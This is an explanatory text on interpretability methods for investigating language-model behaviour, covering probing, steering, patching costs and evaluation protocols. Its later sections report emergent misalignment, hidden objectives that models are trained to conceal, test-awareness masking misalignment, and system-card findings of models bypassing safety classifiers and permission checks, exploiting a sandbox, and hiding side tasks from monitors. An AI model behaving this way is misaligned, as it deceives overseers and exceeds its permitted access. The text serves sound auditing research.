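Researchers disagree about how far to go beyond these simple methods. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks and instead measures its work on proxy tasks (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). A good proxy task is one where success would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the real goal.

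They then start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's reasoning. According to a summary of the post, they add complexity or design new methods only after these baselines have failed. They also allow curiosity-driven exploration, but they limit the time spent on it and check the findings with a proxy task.

Their main example is a pre-release test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly found a misalignment rate of 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda cites this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a case where simple steering worked better than complex methods. The 8% may not be the model's true rate in ordinary use, since the steering removed only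 part of the awareness and could have had side effects. But the increase gave researchers good reason to distrust the 0%, and they didn't need to identify a circuit to find it.

Barez and colleagues summarise the opposing case, Gao's 2025 argument for ambitious interpretability. Gao argues that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures, so researchers should aim for a complete account of a model's algorithms. They would start with lenient measures of feature quality and circuit faithfulness and adopt stricter ones as their methods improve. Gao concedes that current tools fall far short of this goal.

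Other critics object to judging research by its usefulness. One reader, commenting on the DeepMind post, asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues instead that interpretability has disadvantages that black-box methods avoid, so if both compete on the same metric, the interpretability work that survives will be whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it produced any understanding.

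These objections seem stronger as advice to a whole field than to someone investigating one behaviour, and the DeepMind team doesn't say that ambitious work should stop. For a single behaviour, the simple methods take so little effort that very little is lost by trying them first. Even a researcher who wants the full mechanism can use an accurate probe or a working steering vector to decide which layers to patch. Stopping at the simple methods is risky when no available test can reveal the failure that matters.

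### Can the behaviour become prompt pairs and one number?

Patching requires prompt pairs and a behaviour metric F. To check whether they are good enough, we first run both prompts of each pair without patching. If F averages +4 on the original prompts and −4 on the counterfactual ones, there is a contrast of 8 to explain. If the averages are +0.3 and +0.1, there is almost nothing to explain, and dividing by a contrast of 0.2 can turn noise into large normalised effects. Leaving out the pairs that the model gets wrong increases the contrast, but the findings then apply only to cases it gets right.

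Some behaviours have no natural pair of competing words. A condescending tone, for instance, is a property of a whole reply. In such cases, F can be a rating from a person or a language model. This is suitable for testing a steering vector, but each measurement requires a complete reply. Attribution patching won't work because there is no usable gradient from the rating back to the activations.

### Labels, access and dictionaries

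If the concept is known and there are labelled examples, a probe is the obvious place to start. If nobody knows which concept matters, SAE features, lenses and describers can suggest candidates. Labelling often takes less work than it seems, because a language model can write or sort the examples, but a person should check a sample for patterns that reveal the label regardless of the concept. In DeepMind's harmful-intent data, for example, only the harmless prompts contained questions.

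The choice also depends on access to the model. The table adapts the requirements listed in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, with a first row for models researchers can reach only through a chat window or an API.

| What the researcher can do | What this allows |
|---|---|
| Send prompts and read replies | Behavioural tests, prompting, reading any written reasoning |
| Record activations | Probes (with labels), the logit lens (with the output matrix), ranking neurons by activity |
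| Change activations during a run | Patching, ablation, steering |
| Compute gradients | Attribution patching, integrated gradients, fast circuit searches |
| Change the weights | Permanent edits, such as ROME or fine-tuning |

Ranking neurons by activity is the crudest of these methods, but it needs no gradients. Zhang and colleagues describe a study that found neurons active mainly on Chinese text. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, the model replied in English instead. This ablation was important because a highly active neuron may have no effect if later layers cancel its output.

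SAE features are practical only if someone has already trained a dictionary for the right model and layer. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and the cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-9B took thousands of GPU hours. That much compute is hard to justify for a single behaviour when neurons, heads and difference-of-means directions are available immediately.

### What it costs to patch 1,024 heads

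The cost of exact patching grows in proportion to the number of parts. Consider a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 heads in all, and 100 prompt pairs. Running both prompts of every pair takes 200 forward passes. Patching every head on every pair then takes another

1,024 × 100 = 102,400 patched runs.

Attribution patching needs the same 200 forward passes plus 100 backward passes, one for each pair. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 400 forward passes. We can then patch the 50 heads with the highest scores, which takes 50 × 100 = 5,000 more forward passes. The times below assume 0.1 seconds per forward pass.

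| Plan | Forward passes | Backward passes | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch every head | 102,600 | 0 | 2.9 hours |
| Attribution patching only | 200 | 100 | 40 seconds |
| Attribution patching, then patch the top 50 | 5,200 | 100 | 9 minutes |

A practitioner who has three hours should probably patch every head, so that the ranking leaves none out. Screening becomes necessary as the number of parts grows. Patching each head separately at each of 20 token positions would take about 2 million runs, or more than two days. If each layer also has 14,336 neurons, patching every neuron at one position would take almost 46 million runs, or 53 days.

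Attribution patching scores alone aren't enough, because they can be badly wrong about heads. Zhang and Wang found a GPT-2 head that was ranked 27th instead of 7th, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it, while one of 50 would have included it. It is safer to use a long shortlist and then remove the false positives with exact patching.

To check for heads that the shortlist missed, we can also patch the other 974 heads all at once, which takes only 100 runs. If F changes a lot, the shortlist is missing something important. A small change is only mildly reassuring, because the effects of the other heads may cancel out.

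### What a wrong answer would cost

A quick ranking is often enough during exploration, because a wrong guess wastes only a few days. The standard should be higher when other people will rely on the result.

Suppose 100 of every million requests to a chatbot are harmful, and a probe flags 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It will catch 99 harmful requests and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. This may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second, slower check, but not if it blocks the user. A probe's AUROC does not depend on how rare harmful requests are, so the developer can't rely on it here and has to choose the threshold using realistic traffic.

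Interpretability tools can also fail without warning. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector that stops working doesn't produce an error message. They recommend tracking the tools' performance on live data and combining them with behavioural safeguards that may catch what the tools miss.

### Five common situations

| Situation | First method | Follow-up test | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
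| A one-word grammatical or factual choice | Attribution patching on prompt pairs | Patch the leaders exactly, in both directions, on new pairs | Treating the ranking as the mechanism |
| A known concept to monitor | A linear probe | Data from new sources, including harmless lookalikes, at the intended threshold | Assuming that a direction that detects the concept will also control it |
| An unexplained change after training | The same prompts in the old and new models, then descriptions or features of the activations that differ | Remove the suspected training data and retrain, or reverse the suspected internal change | Accepting a plausible description as the cause |
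| A behaviour to suppress | A written instruction, then difference-of-means steering | Complete replies at several strengths, compared with prompting and a random vector | Measuring only the unwanted behaviour |
| A behaviour spread over a long answer | Behavioural tests and the written reasoning | Intervene where answers start to diverge, and score the complete answers | Explaining one token and claiming to have explained the answer |

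When the behaviour is a choice of one word, the practitioner mainly has to decide which parts of the model to score. Attribution patching is accurate enough for neurons, but whole MLP layers require relevance patching, integrated gradients or exact patching. Exact patching is usually practical for MLP layers because a model has few of them.

Barez and colleagues list SAEs and circuit discovery, alongside probes, as promising for monitoring. The harmful-intent results from Gemma 2 suggest that a plain probe is the better starting point. SAE features are still useful for checking what else distinguishes the two sets of examples.

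When a model changes unexpectedly in training, the cause is usually somewhere in the training data or the training objective, so a finding about activations is only half an answer. Barez and colleagues describe several ways to trace a behaviour back to individual training examples. One of them, TracIn, uses saved copies of the model from different points in training:

influence = Σ η · (∇L(test) · ∇L(train)), summed over the saved copies

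Here η is the learning rate, and each ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. To find out why a model replies in Russian, we use an English prompt with a Russian reply as the test example. Suppose η is 0.1 and the gradients for one saved copy of the model are (2, 1) for the test example and (1, −1) for a training example. The influence is 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1, so a step on the training example lowered the loss on the Russian reply by about 0.1, making that reply more likely. TracIn's scores are estimates because it uses only some points in training, and retraining without the suspected examples is a better test.

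A practitioner who wants to suppress a behaviour has to decide how permanent the change needs to be. Steering works only while someone applies it, so it offers little protection once a company has published a model's weights. PISCES, a method for erasing a concept, edits the weights instead. It finds the SAE features for the concept, looks for vectors in the MLP's output matrix that activate them, reverses those features in each vector, and writes the result back. In tests, this reduced accuracy on the target concepts to near chance while largely preserving other abilities. However, Barez and colleagues warn that some prompts may still recover part of the erased knowledge.

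A long answer is the hardest case, because most circuit methods explain a single token. One workaround is to generate many answers to the same prompt and find where they begin to differ. If some solutions to a mathematics problem continue with "factor" and others with "expand", the text up to that point can serve as the prompt and the choice of word as the behaviour. This reduces part of the problem to explaining a single token, but it can't explain a trait that builds up gradually, such as tone. Averaging activations over the whole answer, as the persona vectors method does, is more promising for such traits.

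### An evaluation protocol

After choosing a method, the practitioner has to decide how thoroughly to test its results. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers use incompatible metrics, select favourable examples and leave out obvious baselines. They propose a common protocol with five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and patching effects |
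| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Share of prompts on which changing the parts has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Effects of ablating the parts, and of replacing everything else |
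| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model's behaviour with it than without it |

For paraphrases, the protocol measures whether an intervention on the same parts has the same effect on differently worded prompts:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effects) / (average squared effect)

If the effects on two paraphrases are 2 and 4, their variance is 1 and their average square is 10, so consistency is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the effects are 3 and −3, the variance and the average square are both 9, so consistency is 0. Averaging this score over many prompts can show which parts have effects that depend on the wording.

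Specificity compares the effect on the target behaviour with the effects on all the behaviours tested:

specificity = |effect on the target| / (sum of |effects| on the target and the controls)

Suppose ablating a circuit changes the target by 3 and each of three control behaviours by 0.5. Specificity is then 3/4.5, or 0.67. With twelve such controls, the same circuit would score 3/9, or 0.33. The score is therefore useful for comparing circuits tested on the same controls, but not for comparing studies that chose different ones.

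The protocol has five steps. Researchers first define the model, the layers, the behaviour and what would count as success. Second, they choose baselines, such as random directions, principal components, single neurons or supervised probes. Third, they run the method with different random seeds and settings. Fourth, they measure all five dimensions. For necessity and sufficiency, they also compare the chosen parts with random sets of the same size. Finally, they report every result, including failures and unexplained behaviours.

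The most important checks depend on the method. For an SAE, Barez and colleagues emphasise checking whether features recur across seeds. For a probe, they recommend intervening on its direction and looking for confounding factors in the training examples. For a steering vector, the priorities include checking for side effects and for stability across steering strengths.

The full protocol takes a lot of work, its thresholds are partly arbitrary, and studies with people are slow and subjective. Few practitioners will run all of it for a routine problem. However, random baselines and a complete report take little effort and would prevent many of the errors that the protocol is meant to catch. The more demanding checks make sense when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

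### Can software choose the method?

Mechanist is an attempt to automate these choices. Its agents propose a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, check the result and revise the work. Its library has notes on eleven families of methods and working code for 32 methods. The instructions for each method cover its inputs, settings, outputs and evaluation, along with common failures and what to try next.

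The notes give much the same advice as the procedure above. They suggest magnitude analysis, such as ranking neurons by activity, as a first screen because it needs no backward pass. They treat probe results as claims about what can be decoded, and recommend following them with interventions and narrowing the candidates before exact patching. The library also includes methods for other kinds of model, such as one that labels an image model's units by comparing them with text.

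Wang and colleagues tested Mechanist on 16 recent papers covering nine topics. They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and with AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Each system received only a paper's main claim and had to design and run an experiment to test it. Three human experts and two language models then graded the data, experimental design, execution and analysis.

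The human experts gave Mechanist 87.2% for data, 83.3% for design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores were about 9–13% higher than Claude Code's and 31–38% higher than AI Scientist's. AI Scientist often used up its budget on problems such as missing software and unusual file layouts. Mechanist also ranked first overall in the language models' evaluations, but the differences were smaller.

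Claude Code's mistakes are more instructive than the scores. One experiment required Recursive Feature Machines, a method that finds directions from a model's gradients. Claude Code instead used contrastive activation addition, a difference-of-means method. This is a reasonable way to test whether any direction can steer the behaviour, but it can't test a claim about directions found with Recursive Feature Machines.

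Claude Code also used a fixed steering strength, whereas Mechanist chose the strength on held-out data. Fixing the strength is the more serious error for everyday work. An agent that tries only one strength can reject a correct claim, because a vector that seems useless at that strength may work at a higher one, and a vector that seems to destroy the model's fluency may work at a lower one.

The test is limited because Mechanist's own developers ran it, 16 papers are few for nine topics, and two examples don't show how often a general agent chooses badly. Still, design was Mechanist's lowest score, even with a library written to help with it. On safety papers, its overall score was only 67.4%, against 48.2% for Claude Code. Someone who delegates an experiment to an agent should at least check which method it used, how it chose the settings and what it compared the result with.

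### When to stop

Mechanist runs a quick sanity check before the main experiment, which is a good habit for people too, because some investigations should stop there. If the model rarely shows the behaviour, if F barely differs between the two prompts, or if a probe does just as well on a randomly initialised model, a larger experiment won't help, and the practitioner needs to change the prompts, the metric or the method.

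A search for parts can end when adding more no longer improves the result on new prompts and patching all the remaining parts at once has little effect. Setting the threshold in advance helps, because there will always be another head with a slightly positive score. A developer can stop earlier, as soon as the simplest method meets the target for both the behaviour and its side effects.

Exploration needs a time limit because it has no natural end. Mechanist also limits the number of revisions. It stops when its conclusions hold up across different methods, datasets or models, or when it reaches that limit. If it reaches the limit first, the hypothesis remains undecided, and further attempts with slightly different settings would make a false positive more likely.

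Waiting for a complete explanation is impractical, because even careful work on models far simpler than a chatbot can produce incomplete explanations. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of these networks in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

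A practitioner without a complete explanation can still make a precise claim. For example, a team that searched only the 10% of the model's parts with the highest attribution scores can report that it found no deception circuit among them on the prompts it tested. Someone else can then search the other 90%.

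## What happened when researchers combined the families?

Few researchers run a whole protocol, but some have used methods from more than one family to follow one behaviour from a first question to a final test. A study of how models handle false beliefs began with attribution, while OpenAI's study of models that turn malicious after narrow training began with discovery. Researchers who search for hidden objectives have tried nearly every kind of method, including asking the model directly.

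### What is true and what James thinks

A prompt might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model may then answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked where James thinks it is. Wang and colleagues used their Mechanist system to investigate these mistakes, mainly in Pythia-1B.

Mechanist built its questions from 227 true statements, each paired with a false alternative. It counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the alternative, so guessing would score 0.5. A behaviour with two fixed answers is easy to turn into one number, and Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, so attribution was a sensible place to begin. Mechanist scored each weight θ by its Fisher information,

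F(θ) = average of (∂s/∂θ)²

where s is the log probability of the correct answer, and then combined the scores of each head's weights. If the gradients on two questions are 3 and −3, their average is 0 but the Fisher score is 9. The score therefore picks out weights that the answer is sensitive to, without showing whether they help or hurt. It also involves no counterfactual prompt, so a head that the model needs for recalling any fact would rank highly. Mechanist dealt with this by scoring plain factual questions as well and excluding the heads that stood out on those.

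It then set the leading candidates to zero. The table gives the accuracy on each kind of question and the perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better.

| Heads set to zero | What James thinks | What is true | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 | 7.96 |
| Head 1 of layer 4 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 8.05 |
| Head 5 of layer 7, head 1 of layer 9 and head 1 of layer 12 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 8.23 |

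Random sets of heads had little effect. The scores of 0.34 and 0.21 are well below the 0.5 expected from a model that had lost the relevant information and was guessing, which shows that this model switched to the other answer. The layer 4 head seems to favour the answer stated in the prompt, while the other three favour the fact the model learned in training.

Wang and colleagues call this a theory of belief, but the ablations can't establish that. In every question about James's belief, the correct answer already appears in the prompt, so the layer 4 head might help the model copy a phrase from earlier in the text, whether or not anyone believes it. The templates also mention only one person's belief at a time. Giving James and Mary different false beliefs would be a better test, because copying alone wouldn't determine whose answer to repeat.

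The pattern was also less tidy in other models. In Pythia-2.8B, a single head again stood out for questions about James, but questions about the truth involved 25 heads. In Pythia-410M, Mechanist found no clean set of heads.

Finally, Mechanist tried to correct the mistakes by amplifying the heads. A small probe reads the residual stream and estimates the probability p that a question is of a given kind. The output of the matching heads is then multiplied by

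α = 1 + p(α_max − 1)

In an invented example with p = 0.9 and a maximum of 3, the multiplier is 2.8. If the probe gives a probability above one half that the input is a plain factual question, the heads keep their normal values. The researchers compared this method with a written hint to answer with either the fact or the person's belief, and all the test statements were new.

| Model | Gain from the hint (points) | Gain from amplified heads (points) | Correct answers that amplification made wrong |
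|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 15.3 | 1.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 3.1 | 8.8 | 1.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.1% |

The largest gain came in Pythia-410M, the one model where Mechanist had failed to localise the heads cleanly. It also had the most room to improve, since it started at 0.46 on questions about James. Its gain shows that amplification is useful but is little evidence for the theory. A fairer test of the hint would use models trained to follow instructions, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored only 0.49 and 0.55 on a multiple-choice version of the belief questions.

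### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Ranking heads would have been less helpful for emergent misalignment, because nobody knew what kind of change to look for. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it recommend crimes and give other malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and the insecure code itself didn't explain why.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model's suggestions for making quick money included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice did not have this effect.

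The OpenAI team then looked for the internal difference, a procedure called model diffing:

1. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from pre-training. It had 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. They kept the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its replies coherent.
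4. They steered the misaligned models away from the same ten features, which reduced the misalignment.
5. They read passages that activate each feature most strongly, to work out what it represents.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice. This suggests that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, some more likely than others to give bad advice, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters and so brings out the rest of their behaviour too.

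The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but the activation reflected a real problem, since other tests showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

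Steering in both directions is good evidence that a feature can control behaviour. As with the unknown-entity feature in Gemma, it is weaker evidence that the models use the feature at its natural strength, because the team tuned each steering strength for the largest effect that left most replies coherent. A more direct test would copy the feature's values from a misaligned model into the original one. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways, and no model's behaviour matched what any single feature produced.

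Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case for auditing. They already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that revealed it, and the fine-tuning was short. When they ranked features on the training data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But the steering test requires a behaviour to measure, so it isn't clear how to confirm a feature's role in misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

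Later work has kept the basic idea but tightened the comparisons. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with a second model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. Suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises a "medicine" feature by 3 and a persona feature by 2, while fine-tuning on good medical advice raises them by 3 and 0. Subtracting the second model's increases from the first's leaves only the persona feature.

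Another worry is that features chosen because their activation rose in misaligned models may be only a result of the misalignment, not a cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists, then intervening on them with matched random directions as controls. It also cites a 2025 finding by Soligo and colleagues that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction.

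*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests instead that harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and stable. It proposes an experiment that could separate the two accounts. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve how each of its characters answers a questionnaire. If the assistant still turned harmful, a shift towards bad characters would be enough to explain the change.

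### The search for a hidden objective

In both of those studies, the researchers could see the behaviour from the start, but an auditor may have to find it first. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a secret objective, which was to do whatever it predicted the reward models used in training would score highly. They also trained it to hide this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model, and three found it.

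The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) credits the success to inspecting active SAE features, but the teams also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing itself. The game therefore shows that privileged access helps, but four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of access to the model's internals from the effect of access to its training data.

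Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used either example conversations or invented documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model, mildly or more strongly, not to confess to it.

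The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in each test it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous rule. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools were better ways of questioning the model. One makes the model continue raw text without the chat format, another makes it write the user's next message, and a third supplies the opening words of its reply. Using these tools directly made no difference, with success rates of 34.5–35.0%. When a helper model wrote many varied inputs and collected the results, the rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%.

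The internal tools were SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confessing | Average change from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
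| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The agent's difficulty in using the tools' output explains part of this. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. This was a good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's results, at 22.3%, because the steered models produced false confessions that the agent pursued. A more capable agent might make better use of the same clues, so these results depend on the agent as well as the tool.

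SAEs did help in some cases. In the easiest of the models opposed to AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when SAE features about regulation and criticism of government guided its questions. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the helper-assisted questioning tools.

*AuditBench* therefore favours questioning, but planted behaviours may be unusually easy to draw out by questioning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested 163 models with planted biases in medical settings. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor without internal tools found it (a correlation of 0.79). *Pando* (2026) controls for this by training models whose explanations of their own decisions are true, false or missing. When the explanations were true, prompting did at least as well as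 every internal method. When they were false or missing, gradient-based attribution stood out among the internal methods. Questioning can also fail altogether. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which auditors who could only query the models could not identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for internal tools. The researchers planted objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called "Lunaria Mousse", in two models. They trained an SAE on the part of each model's activations that a dictionary shared with other models couldn't explain. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, the ranking compared prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that didn't, and the models openly recommended the dessert, so anyone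 with those prompts could have found the objective by reading the replies.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to behaviours that nobody planted. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that the training method strongly affects how readable a planted behaviour is, and that few patterns held across behaviours, tools and models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage in auditing games carries over to natural behaviours.

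### When the order of methods mattered

In the emergent misalignment study, discovery had to come before intervention. Steering with all 2.1 million features on 44 prompts would have taken about 92 million replies, even at one strength. Steering with the 1,000 features whose activation rose most took 44,000 replies. But the ranking could not have replaced the steering, because someone who read the labels of only the top nine features would have missed all ten that survived. The toxic persona ranked tenth, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

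Order mattered less in the belief study. The model was small, with only 128 heads, so Mechanist could have ablated each head and found the one in layer 4 without any ranking. The ranking was more useful for finding the group of three, since 128 heads can form 341,376 groups of that size.

Auditors may benefit from questioning a model before they look at any tool's output. In *AuditBench*, agents that could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing system, did slightly worse than agents with chat alone (30.9% against 35.5%). The agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Clues from a model's internals may distract auditors in the same way, and are probably most useful once ordinary questions have stopped turning up anything new.

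Simpler methods would have been enough for parts of all three investigations. Plain chat reliably revealed planted behaviours that show in ordinary replies, such as flattery. The OpenAI team trained reasoning models to give bad advice, and some wrote about having a "bad boy persona" before they answered, so reading their reasoning would have suggested the persona hypothesis without an SAE. The team also didn't need the feature to repair GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each reduced misalignment to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The SAE's distinctive contributions were the early warning and a hypothesis about models that don't write out their reasoning.

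### Audits of frontier models

Developers now use these methods on models they are about to release. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes trying activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for its alignment assessment.

The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that spring combined two of the families, discovery and attribution. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then used gradient attribution to identify the features that mattered for a given action. These features had labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports that representations of rule-breaking and concealment were active during some forbidden actions even when the model's written reasoning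 gave no sign of them. Behavioural tests could hardly have shown this. But a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might respond to the subject of suspicion rather than to an intention to avoid it, and distinguishing the two would require an intervention.

In June, Anthropic similarly concluded that Claude Mythos 5 is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. Behavioural tests had already revealed these actions, so interpretability contributed only the claim about the model's awareness.

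Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, bases its main findings on the model's behaviour. An automated behavioural audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5. Monitoring of use inside the company found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it shouldn't have had access to. The analyses of the model's internals appear in a part of the card about how far to trust the assessment, which suggests that Anthropic used them mainly to check the behavioural results.

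That check may become more important. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If auditors can't rely on the written reasoning, their situation is closer to the one in *Pando* where the model's explanations are false or missing and questioning alone loses its advantage.
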